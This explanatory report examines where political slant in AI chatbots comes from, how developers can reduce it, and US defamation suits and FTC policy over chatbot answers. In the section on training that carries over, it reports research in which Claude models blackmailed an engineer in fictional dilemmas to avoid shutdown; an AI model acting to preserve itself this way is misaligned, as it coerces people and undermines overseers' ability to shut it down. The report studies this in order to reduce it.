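| Adding an argument for the other side | 27 |
| Adding arguments for both sides | 25 |
| Reversing the question | 15 |

GPT-4o-mini favored Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Türkiye's when asked in Turkish. Across disputes between countries with different languages, stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7 percent of cases. Alali and colleagues infer that the bias on such issues comes from pretraining. Greek web pages mostly support Greece's position, and a Greek prompt makes the model draw more on Greek text.

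That is plausible, but the lead of 30 over 27 is too small to mean much. The researchers translated only the 18 of the 24 questions that were tied to particular countries, which lowers the count for language. But where a dispute involved two languages, they counted a change if either language produced one, which raises that count.

Bladon and Bent's results also make the pretraining explanation less certain. If pretraining text alone caused the language effect, base models should show it as strongly as chat models do. Switching from English to Chinese moved the French company Mistral's base model by 0.60 on the study's log-odds scale and its chat model by 2.64. But Mistral's models often avoided a direct answer, and across all seven pairs of base and chat models, the chat models did not shift significantly more. A slant that changes with the language is therefore a reason to suspect pretraining,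 but it doesn't rule out post-training.

### Example answers and preference ratings

Post-training usually starts with the developer collecting requests paired with good replies, which the model learns to imitate. In preference training, which usually follows, people or AI models compare two replies to the same request, and the model learns to write more like the preferred one. Slant can enter if the example replies or the raters favour one side.

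Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models through both stages and saved copies throughout training. The models came from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

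For each topic *T*, the researchers calculated the average probability *v* of each stance *s*. The drift in a stage of training is the change in that probability:

*M* = *v*after(*T*, *s*) − *v*before(*T*, *s*)

For example, if the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the drift is +0.3. The researchers also recorded how much of the stage had passed before the probability neared its highest or lowest point.

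Training on example answers shifted the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training the smallest Llama on WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was already near its peak after 9 percent of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, made it more supportive of immigration (+0.15) but hardly more neutral (+0.01).

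The datasets have the same tendencies. In WildChat, 72.3 percent of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67 percent were supportive. Developers use both mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach politics. A developer who trains a model on conversations with another company's chatbot may unknowingly give it that chatbot's political tendencies.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two widely used sets of preference ratings, using three common algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO). They conclude that this changed the models' stances very little, but not all the changes they report were small. With one set of ratings, the probability of a supportive answer on abortion rose by only 0.05 to 0.11. On climate change it rose by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

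The ratings data seems to be the reason where the effect was small. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style or length and take much the same stance, so the model learns little about politics from comparing them. To test this, the researchers had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supportive answers as preferred and retrained the smallest Llama. The results for immigration depended heavily on the algorithm.

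| Algorithm | Change in probability of a supportive answer | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | It penalises the model for moving away from its starting point |
| DPO | +0.53 | It amplifies a stance the model already favours |
| SimPO | +0.15 | It stops pushing once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one |

PPO's objective shows how the penalty works. The model tries to maximise

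E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · *D*KL(*π* ‖ *π*ref)

*r* is the score that a separate model, trained on the ratings, gives to answer *y* for request *x*. The second term measures how far the current model *π* has moved from *π*ref, the model as it was after training on the example answers. A larger *β* penalizes this movement more heavily, and the researchers saw larger shifts when they reduced it.

When the researchers marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward them. Preference training seems to strengthen a stance more easily than it reverses one. A developer who wants to remove a slant should therefore check the example answers first. Preference ratings can also help, provided that the paired answers differ in stance and the algorithm allows the model's stance to shift.

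*Value Drifts* leaves out pretraining, and its largest models have 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle how ChatGPT or Claude acquired their leanings. It does cite a 2026 post on Google's Gemini that found a similar pattern for safety behaviour.

### Retraining toward a chosen ideology

If example answers set a model's stances, someone should be able to choose its politics by choosing the examples. Rozado tested two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, each given extra training on text from one side. All four methods placed both models on the intended side, and their overall scores were further from the centre than any other model's. But RightwingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. Rozado describes this kind of retraining as relatively cheap.

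This shows that a slant is easy to add, but not how commercial chatbots got theirs. The same ease helps developers who want to move a model toward balance, but anyone with a downloaded copy can move it away again. Ceron and colleagues cite research in which changing a model's politics in one language also affected its positions in others, so developers may not have to correct a slant separately in every language.

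### Written principles

Some developers also write down how the model should behave and use the document in training. Anthropic calls Claude's constitution "the final authority" and wants any other training or instruction to be consistent with it. The wording of a principle can introduce slant, for instance by treating a disputed question as settled. Even an even-handed principle can produce slanted answers if the AI model that applies it during training is slanted.

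A developer would isolate this source by training two copies of a model on different versions of one principle and keeping everything else the same. Outsiders can read a published principle and object to it, but they can't run this experiment on a closed model. The fix is to rewrite the principle and retrain the model, because changing the document alone doesn't affect a model already trained on the old version.

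### System prompts and the user's own words

The system prompt is the easiest source to isolate, because a tester can ask the same model the same questions with and without it. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 this way, using the prompt on even-handedness from Anthropic's web app. The score for consistent tone rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but the helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, so the average of the two barely changed. Helpfulness fell because many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful.

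Bladon and Bent told the Qwen chat model to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". Its lean toward China fell by 56 percent when they asked which country acted more justifiably and by 36 percent when they asked which acted less justifiably. An instruction can therefore reduce a slant that came from training, but much of the slant may remain. Such an instruction doesn't have to make answers worse, since American readers in the study by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer preferred the answers models wrote when told to be neutral.

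Models differ in how far they follow political instructions. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) used the system prompt to assign models a left-wing or right-wing role, then asked yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Most models, including GPT-4.1, answered much the same in both roles, but two small GPT-5 models and Google's Gemma 2 changed markedly. Putting political questions with sample answers in the user's message had a larger effect, which grew with the number of samples. But when the researchers reversed the wording of the test questions, most models moved in the opposite direction to the samples, so it isn't clear that those models had picked up the ideology.

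A description of a person can also shift a model's answers, even if it includes no political label. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass test while playing 200,000 invented characters. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave answers that covered 14 to 35 percent of the compass, and the largest models' answers covered up to 49 percent. A chatbot that remembers a user's job and interests might likewise lean differently for that user than in a tester's fresh session. However, these models were playing a role, so a remembered profile could have a smaller effect.

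### Web search

If a chatbot's search tool returns mostly one side's pages, the answer may lean that way even if the model itself doesn't. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions with search on and off, then giving the same model different pages to read.

Indirect evidence suggests that search results could have a large effect on a model's stance. Alali and colleagues found that adding a brief opposing argument to the prompt changed the model's stance in 45 of 216 cases. For example, GPT-5 agreed that demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, but disagreed when given a short counterargument. If a sentence can do this, several pages of search results probably can too.

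The developer can fix this by changing how the tool selects sources, or by instructing the model to search for pages from both sides. Retraining the model can change how it uses the pages, but not which ones it receives.

### Consistency training

A developer can also train a model toward balance without first finding the source of its slant. The simplest way is to retrain it on balanced example answers. *Value Drifts* suggests that this would work quickly, but that the examples need substance. Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made models neutral partly because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers that resembled refusals.

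Phan and colleagues use rewards instead of example answers. Their method, Political Consistency Training, takes about 500 prompts for tone and 500 for helpfulness. For each topic in the tone set, an AI model first writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. The model under training then writes its own answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro places it between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. The reward for an answer depends on the kind of prompt:

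- Helpfulness prompts: reward = *r*help(*h*)
- Tone prompts: reward = *r*bias(*b*) × *r*aux(*h*aux)

In these formulas, *h* is the judge's helpfulness score and *b* is the position between the two partisan answers. The reward *r*bias is highest at the midpoint and falls toward either side. The last factor, *r*aux, depends on a second helpfulness score, *h*aux. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a perfectly balanced answer earns no reward if it is unhelpful.

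The gains on Phan and colleagues' own test, described in the first section, were scored by a different judge, GPT-5.5, so the model had not simply learned to write answers that Gemini rates highly. The trained Qwen model has only 14 billion parameters, but its tone was more consistent than that of every commercial model they tested. The most consistent of those, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 percent. On Anthropic's even-handedness test, whose prompts look quite different, the Qwen model's score rose from 82 to 98 percent, and its refusals fell from 4 percent to zero.

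The model's policy preferences also moved toward the centre. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between US policy proposals and compared its choices with those of simulated politicians. On the resulting scale, Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, which is still on the Democratic side.

The main weakness is that the two partisan answers define the midpoint. If the left-leaning answer is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint moves to the right, and the model learns to aim for it. Phan and colleagues audited the partisan answers for this imbalance, but AI models wrote them all. The reward also has no separate term for accuracy. The researchers say the method leaves consensus positions alone, but a developer would need to check this on factual disputes where one side is wrong.

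Consistency training needs few prompts, but it needs a capable judge, and a stronger judge reduced slant more. The training covers only single replies on topics from American and Western politics, so a model could still become slanted over a long conversation, or on an issue that matters only in India or Brazil.

### When training carries over

Training may improve a model only on questions that resemble the training examples. The clearest evidence concerns safety behaviour rather than political slant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also discussed the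 ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

But training on situations so close to the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits. Anthropic's researchers did better by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the training text, and it also improved results on a separate audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Gains from such documents survived later training.

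Narrow training also had limited effects in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in that training.

If political slant works the same way, a developer could train a model on mirrored requests and have it score almost 100 percent on a test of mirrored requests, while its behavior in ordinary conversations barely changed. Phan and colleagues have some evidence against this, since their model improved on prompts and policy choices that it had not trained on. Still, Anthropic's test also uses mirrored political requests, so it is fairly similar to the training. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that developers should include the reasons for even-handedness in the training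 data as well as balanced answers, though it is still unknown whether this works for politics.

### Comparing the repairs

The fastest repairs are also the easiest to reverse.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction in the system prompt | Immediate | The developer's own app; other businesses and people with downloaded copies can leave it out | Until someone edits the prompt |
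| Different search sources | Fast, with no retraining | Only answers that use search | Varies as websites and search rankings change |
| Balanced example answers | A new round of post-training | Every product that uses the new version, but perhaps only on familiar kinds of question | Later training can undo it |
| Consistency training | An extra round of post-training, with about 1,000 prompts for a small model | Tested on American topics and single replies | Later training can undo it |
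| Rebalanced pretraining text | Requires a new model | Everything that developers build on that model | Probably the longest, although post-training can override it |

A developer facing a justified complaint could sensibly change the system prompt first and retrain the model later. But the complaint may fade once the prompt has changed, and the developer may then never retrain it.

### A short diagnostic

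No single observation proves a cause, but some patterns make one source much more likely than the others.

- **The base model already leans the same way in coherent free text.** Suspect the pretraining text. A neutral score on a multiple-choice test doesn't clear it.
- **The base model is close to neutral but the chat model leans.** Suspect post-training. If the lean appears early, while the model is learning from example answers, check those before the preference ratings.
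- **The stance changes with the language of the prompt.** Suspect differences between the pretraining texts in those languages, and check whether the base model changes too.
- **Answers repeat a questionable assumption from the developer's written principles.** Suspect the principles, although only a comparison between two trained versions can confirm it.
- **The lean disappears when the tester removes the system prompt.** Suspect the prompt. If the lean merely shrinks, training probably contributes as well.
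- **The lean appears only when search is on.** Suspect the choice of sources, and test the model again with different pages.
- **One user sees the lean but a fresh session doesn't show it.** Suspect the earlier conversation or what the chatbot remembers about that user.

Outsiders can usually test how language, search and a fresh session affect a closed model's answers. They can test it without the system prompt only if the developer offers that access. They would need the base model to tell whether a slant comes from pretraining or post-training, and copies saved between training on example answers and training on preference ratings to tell which of those two produced it. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer can run either test.

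## Suing a developer over what its model says

A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over internal records, some of which might show where a slant came from. But American law gives no general right to sue over a chatbot's one-sided answers. People who think a model is biased against them have therefore sued for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person. Most slanted answers contain no such statement. For example, nobody was defamed when the Alibaba model gave arguments only for abolishing the death penalty, or when GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at greater length than Islam.

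The best-known plaintiff is Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He sued Meta in April 2025 and Google that October because their chatbots had falsely linked him to crimes.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, it must refer to the plaintiff, it must reach a third party, the third party must understand its defamatory meaning, and the plaintiff must suffer injury. The test in Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, is worded differently and includes fault, but negligence in failing to find out the truth can be enough.

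Falsity is often easier to prove than publication, because a court can check whether, for example, an arrest took place. To prove publication, the plaintiff must show that a third party saw the false claim. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same article, but a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person. If that person is the plaintiff, they have to find somebody else who asked a similar question and got the false claim.

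Public figures must also prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This doesn't require spite, but the plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. Nobody at a developer normally reads an answer before the user does, so plaintiffs notify the company of a false claim, then argue that it knew about every later repetition. The US Supreme Court set the actual malice standard in 1964, and it still applies. Mike Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt in July 2026 that the court had declined to hear an appeal in which the lawyer Alan Dershowitz hoped to overturn it.

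Developers also point to their warnings that chatbots make mistakes. In Parvini (2025), *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*, the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann says that companies can't escape liability for defamation "just by slapping a disclaimer on". He thinks a warning can make a statement sound less like an assertion, but a blanket warning doesn't protect a company in every case.

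### Whether Section 230 protects chatbot answers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people usually can't sue Facebook over a user's post. The dispute about chatbots is whether their answers count as information somebody else provided.

When Starbuck's lawyer complained to Meta, someone replied from a Facebook support address that the company did not see how it could be responsible and suggested contacting whoever had posted the content. But Meta's own model had written it, and the lawyer had already argued in a demand letter that Section 230 therefore did not apply. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer (2026) also argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

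A developer can argue that Section 230 protects it because models learn from text that other people wrote. This defence is stronger when an answer closely summarises a web page, since the answer then looks more like third-party information. It is weakest for fabrications, such as an invented arrest, which are what people sue over. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, and Adams did not rule on it.

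Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, falsely tied two Munich publishers to scams. According to Glyn Moody on Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich found that the summaries drew connections that none of the linked sources contained. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content under German law and temporarily barred the company from repeating the claims.

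### Starbuck v. Meta

In August 2024, an X user posted a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. *Starbuck v Meta* (Russell, Gellar and Baughman, 2025), the complaint his lawyers later filed, states that he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never been arrested. He publicly challenged Meta's executives, and his lawyer sent the company a demand letter the same day. About two and a half weeks later, Meta's lawyer said the company had made "enhancements" and considered the matter closed.

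According to the complaint, Meta's repair failed. In December 2024, after Meta had released a new version of its Llama model, the chatbot still told a relative and a colleague of Starbuck's that he had been at the riot. By April 2025, it refused to answer typed questions about him. But when Starbuck asked who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, Meta AI named him, then repeated the riot claim in its next answer. Meta AI's voice feature also falsely claimed that he had pleaded guilty and suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights.

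The block seems to have caught Starbuck's name in typed requests without changing the underlying model. His lawyers blamed the training data, though a model can also invent claims that don't appear there.

Starbuck asked for more than $5 million, punitive damages and an order to stop Meta AI from repeating any statement about him that the court found defamatory. He did not ask the court to address political slant. His lawyers warned that Meta's conduct could harm any American, "regardless of her political affiliation".

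Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had apologised by the evening after the filing. Parvini quotes him admitting that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that Starbuck agreed to advise Meta's Product Policy team on reducing political bias and hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. The suit had not asked the court to address political bias. CNN's Clare Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta would not discuss the financial terms or say whether it was paying Starbuck for the advice.

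In a joint statement, Starbuck and Kaplan said that Meta had made "tremendous strides" in improving accuracy and reducing ideological and political bias since it began talking to Starbuck. The statement gave no test, score or model version. The closest outside measurement is Anthropic's November 2025 test, in which Llama 4 came last for even-handedness. That result doesn't refute the statement, because Meta had released Llama 4 before Starbuck sued and could have changed the instructions in its own app, which a test of the underlying model would miss.

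Even if someone measured an improvement, it would be hard to attribute it to the lawsuit. Duffy recounts that Meta had already moved to the right that year by promoting Kaplan, a prominent Republican, and ending its partnerships with outside fact-checkers. In July, President Trump had also signed an order against ideological bias in the models that the federal government buys.

Others feared that Starbuck's advice would introduce a new slant. DeSmog's *Meta Put a Climate Change Denier in Charge of Fighting AI Bias* reports warnings from climate advocates that his views could compromise what Meta's users read about the climate. He had told CNN that humans have "very little control" over the climate. If Meta's models repeated that view, their answers would become less accurate, so the change would not be a correction. But this prediction about his influence needs testing as much as the claim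 of tremendous strides does.

### How OpenAI defeated a similar claim

Starbuck and Meta settled without a ruling on whether Meta had defamed him. A few months earlier, in May 2025, OpenAI had won a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the conservative radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial after the parties have had the chance to gather evidence.

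Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a law firm's analysis, explains why Walters lost. Riehl testified that he did not believe the answer at first, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters presented no testimony, documents or expert report to show that OpenAI was negligent. The court also considered Walters a public figure for the purposes of the case. It found no actual malice, partly because OpenAI had gone to "great lengths" to reduce hallucinations and had warned users about errors.

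The decision gives developers a reason to reduce false statements. It also gives them a reason to add warnings, which cost much less.

### Starbuck v. Google

Google tried to use the Walters decision to end Starbuck's second suit, in which he seeks $15 million. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025) reports that a Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, its earlier chatbot, which the company had addressed in 2023. But the 22 statements on which Starbuck is suing, listed in Adams, all date from between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and, again, the Capitol riot. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Starbuck cites the Bard episode mainly to argue that Google already knew about the problem.

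Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At this stage, Delaware judges accept a plaintiff's factual allegations and ask whether success is possible, a test that is easier for plaintiffs to meet than the "plausibility" that federal courts require. Her ruling is therefore weak evidence of who will win. Plaintiffs of any politics can use the Delaware court. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, is suing Fox News there.

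Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. He had alleged that his children and colleagues did, that two people had approached him about such claims, and that output from Google's AI said false information about him had gone to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on the chatbot's output while claiming that it was habitually false. Adams replied that she could not assume it was always false. She acknowledged that he might struggle to prove publication later, and his lawyer conceded that they would probably need the two people's names and testimony.

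Google also argued that if Starbuck had elicited the statements himself, this would "foreclose any claim for defamation". Mind Matters (2025), a commentary site, objected that Google was blaming people for asking the wrong question. But someone who prompts a chatbot until it accuses him of a crime has not shown that anyone else saw the accusation, so evidence from other users will matter more than his own screenshots.

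To show actual malice, Starbuck relied partly on two letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Neither side gave the court copies. Adams found it possible that the letters identified the same false claims and reached people who could have acted but did nothing. Google argued that its disclaimers ruled out malice, but Adams had no evidence of which warning each user saw. The Georgia court had that kind of evidence, including unrebutted testimony from OpenAI's expert in Walters's case.

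Finally, Google argued that Tennessee law applied and required Starbuck to plead actual harm. Adams held that Starbuck's allegations of emotional distress were enough under either state's law.

### The claim that Google engineered the bias

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people the company's executives disagree with politically. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) highlights this as a theory for proving actual malice. Adams called it sensational but would not disregard it before discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. She reasoned that the AI might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately.

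That is possible in the very weak sense that Delaware's rules require, but the chatbot's confession is poor evidence for it. A chatbot generates a confession the same way it generates any other text, and it normally has no access to its developer's motives or to other users' conversations, so the figure of 2,843,917 users is poor evidence too. Leading questions can also produce the answers they suggest, and Google argues that manipulative prompts produced this confession. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another Gemini response cited in Starbuck's suit, which described the model's "dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. If Gemini does have that tendency, that is another reason to doubt the confession.

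A better test would be to ask the model the same questions about equally prominent activists on the left and right, then count the accusations it invents. Even if it invented far more about conservatives, that could be an accident of training. To show intent, Starbuck would need evidence such as an internal instruction or a message between employees.

Discovery could turn up such documents or show that none exist. It could also reveal which prompts produced the confession, who received the false statements, whether anyone at Google could have stopped the model from repeating them, and what the two letters said. Because Starbuck alleges bias against political opponents in general, he can argue for records well beyond answers about himself, perhaps including Google's internal tests for slant. But a judge may narrow such a request, and companies often obtain orders that keep what they hand over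 confidential. The public might learn nothing unless the documents came out in a later ruling or at trial.

No later ruling in the case had appeared in the news by early December 2026.

### What a suit can obtain

Suits over chatbot answers have so far produced narrower results than the publicity suggests.

| Result | Example | Likely effect on general slant |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | PPC Land knew of no US award over a chatbot's answer as of October 2025 | Indirect, if the developer fears more suits |
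| Blocked output | Meta AI's refusal to discuss Starbuck | None, and it adds a refusal |
| Court order | The Munich ban on repeating claims about two publishers | None beyond those claims |
| Settlement term | Starbuck's advisory role at Meta | Possible, but neither side published a measurement |
| Internal documents | Possible in the Google case | None directly, though they could reveal a cause |

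A court order against a chatbot is deliberately narrow. Starbuck's lawyers acknowledged in the Meta complaint that a permanent order would have to wait until a trial had found statements false, and could cover only what was found false. To get one, they would also have needed to transfer the case to another Delaware court or have the judge specially designated.

If Google made its chatbot perfectly accurate about Starbuck, the chatbot's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test would probably stay the same, because that test covers policies and political arguments. A one-sided answer on gun control would remain one-sided. A model could also be even-handed on every policy question and still falsely accuse people of crimes. The Munich publishers' complaint was not about political bias.

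The parties to a settlement can agree to things that a court would not order. A plaintiff who wants to reduce slant could ask the developer to name a test, publish the model's score before changing it, and repeat the test on later versions. The terms that Meta and Starbuck made public include none of these steps.

### Changes before any judgment

The better argument for lawsuits is that they change developers' behaviour without a verdict. Starbuck complained to Meta for more than eight months and got only a faulty block on his name. After he sued, he got a public apology by the next evening and a settlement in just over three months. Other developers could see this and decide that handling complaints properly is cheaper than going to court.

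Both rulings give developers a reason to reduce false claims and act on complaints. OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations helped its defense, while the letters to Google's legal department helped Starbuck survive the motion to dismiss. A sensible company would now record each complaint, send it to someone who can act, and check that the model no longer makes the false claim, even when a user describes the person without naming them. Volokh and Bambauer ask whether such suits could reshape AI development or expose companies to a surge of costly litigation, and both could happen.

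The legal risk comes from false statements about particular people, so developers have most reason to prevent those. A company can reduce the risk without changing answers that are accurate but one-sided. It can also refuse to discuss controversial people. Grimmelmann notes that AI companies say they would have to make their products less useful, or shut them down, if courts held them liable for every harmful output. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Meta's block shows how easily a developer can choose to refuse.

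This caution could become slanted. If conservatives sue more often than liberals, a developer might check answers about conservatives more carefully, or refuse more questions about them. Users would then see fewer false accusations against conservative public figures, or get less information about them, but the model's answers on taxes, abortion and immigration would not change.

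## Using consumer-protection law, and the free-speech limits on it

Consumer-protection law covers false statements about products, so officials who think a chatbot is slanted can use it even if the chatbot has never made a false statement about a person, which a defamation claim would require. The main federal provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the states have similar laws.

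The argument that slant is deceptive is that a developer promises accurate or objective answers but secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as promoting a political view. Users then believe something false about the product, and that belief affects what they choose or do. A slanted answer alone doesn't prove any of these claims.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, made a version of this argument in letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and some had put Donald Trump last. Bailey wrote that this might break Missouri's law against deceptive trade practices. He demanded internal records about how the companies design their chatbots, including any on suppressing or down-ranking material to produce a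 curated answer. That request could cover almost every document about training. Microsoft got a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had refused to rank the presidents.

The rankings were poor evidence of deception. There is no agreed way to rank presidents on antisemitism, so Bailey would have struggled to show that a last-place ranking was false. He also could not have told from the answers whether anyone had designed the chatbots to give them. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI that September without suing any of the four companies over the rankings, and no suit appears to have followed.

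### The FTC's proposed statement

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models. Trump was particularly concerned about state laws that require changes to models' "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) responded on 1 July with a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which it approved by 2 votes to 0.

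PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the nine-page document. The FTC reasons that AI companies have spent years marketing their products as tools that aim for the best possible answer, and that people now trust them with medical, financial and personal questions. If a company secretly trains its model to put something else first, that can be deceptive, whatever the company's motive. One example is a model trained to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. Inside Privacy (2026), a law-firm blog, points out that the policy does not cover ordinary hallucinations, because they come from the technology's limits.

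A company could avoid liability by telling users that its model puts other goals ahead of the ones they asked for or would expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be.

As far as the public record shows, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is still only a proposal. The Federal Register listed it as proposed at the end of August, a month after the comment period closed, and no news of a final version had appeared by early December. Even a final version would not bind anyone. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance. To punish a developer, the FTC would still have to bring a case and prove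 each step.

### What developers promise

The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and OpenAI's remark that it is working hard to make AI "more useful and reliable". *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a free-market think tank's response, calls such language puffery, meaning praise too vague to prove false. It cites a 2020 case in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim by PragerU, a conservative video producer, that YouTube had broken its promises about free speech. The court held that lines such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" were opinion.

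The FTC took a similar view in 2004, when the activist group MoveOn asked it to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. Encyclopedias have made stronger claims of neutrality than any chatbot's marketing. The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* promised fairness without political or religious bias "of any kind", and Szóka and colleagues say the FTC has never policed an encyclopedia's objectivity.

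They are probably right about slogans, but developers sometimes make more precise claims, such as OpenAI's that under 0.01 percent of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. If OpenAI had invented that figure, the FTC could prove it from the company's records without deciding what neutrality is. Sayyed (2026), in a separate comment published by TechFreedom, thinks the FTC's theory of implied promises departs from its own policy on deception, but he agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5. One drawback of enforcing the law only against precise claims is that a company that publishes a test score would run more legal risk than one that just calls its chatbot truth-seeking.

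### Steering and accident

The FTC's theory requires a deliberate choice, but much of the slant that researchers have traced, such as slant learned from pretraining text, may not be deliberate. That kind of slant could remain even if the FTC won every case against hidden steering.

The FTC's proposal contains few real examples of hidden steering. According to BCLP, all but one of its examples are hypothetical, and the real one concerns a company that exaggerated how well its conversational AI could replace people. A better example is xAI's Grok, which in May 2025 began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to direct Grok's answers on a political topic. The FTC warns about steering toward "equity", but Grok's case shows that a model can also be steered to the right.

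There is also a dispute about what counts as steering. In a joint comment, the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that developers have no unaltered model to go back to. A model fresh from pretraining is barely usable, and every later stage requires someone to choose which answers are better. PPC Land notes that the FTC doesn't define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

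This objection is strong against any rule that treats the unaltered model as neutral. It is weaker when a hidden instruction contradicts what the company tells its users, since the FTC could compare the instruction with the company's statements. Published instructions are a harder case. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is public, so steering that follows it is not exactly secret, but few users read it, and the FTC wants notices that users will see.

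### What users expect and whether it matters to them

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was material and likely to mislead people acting reasonably, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains. It does not have to find a particular person who was fooled. The FTC usually presumes that an explicit claim matters to consumers. For implied claims, it generally needs more evidence, such as a survey.

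The proposal's evidence about users is thin. The FTC says consumers accept AI answers without further fact-checking over 90 percent of the time. Szóka and colleagues trace this claim to a Forbes column about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7 percent of users "check facts and claims that matter" in their conversations with Claude. The figure doesn't show that users believe Claude is politically neutral, because they may skip checking when they are busy or don't much care about the answer.

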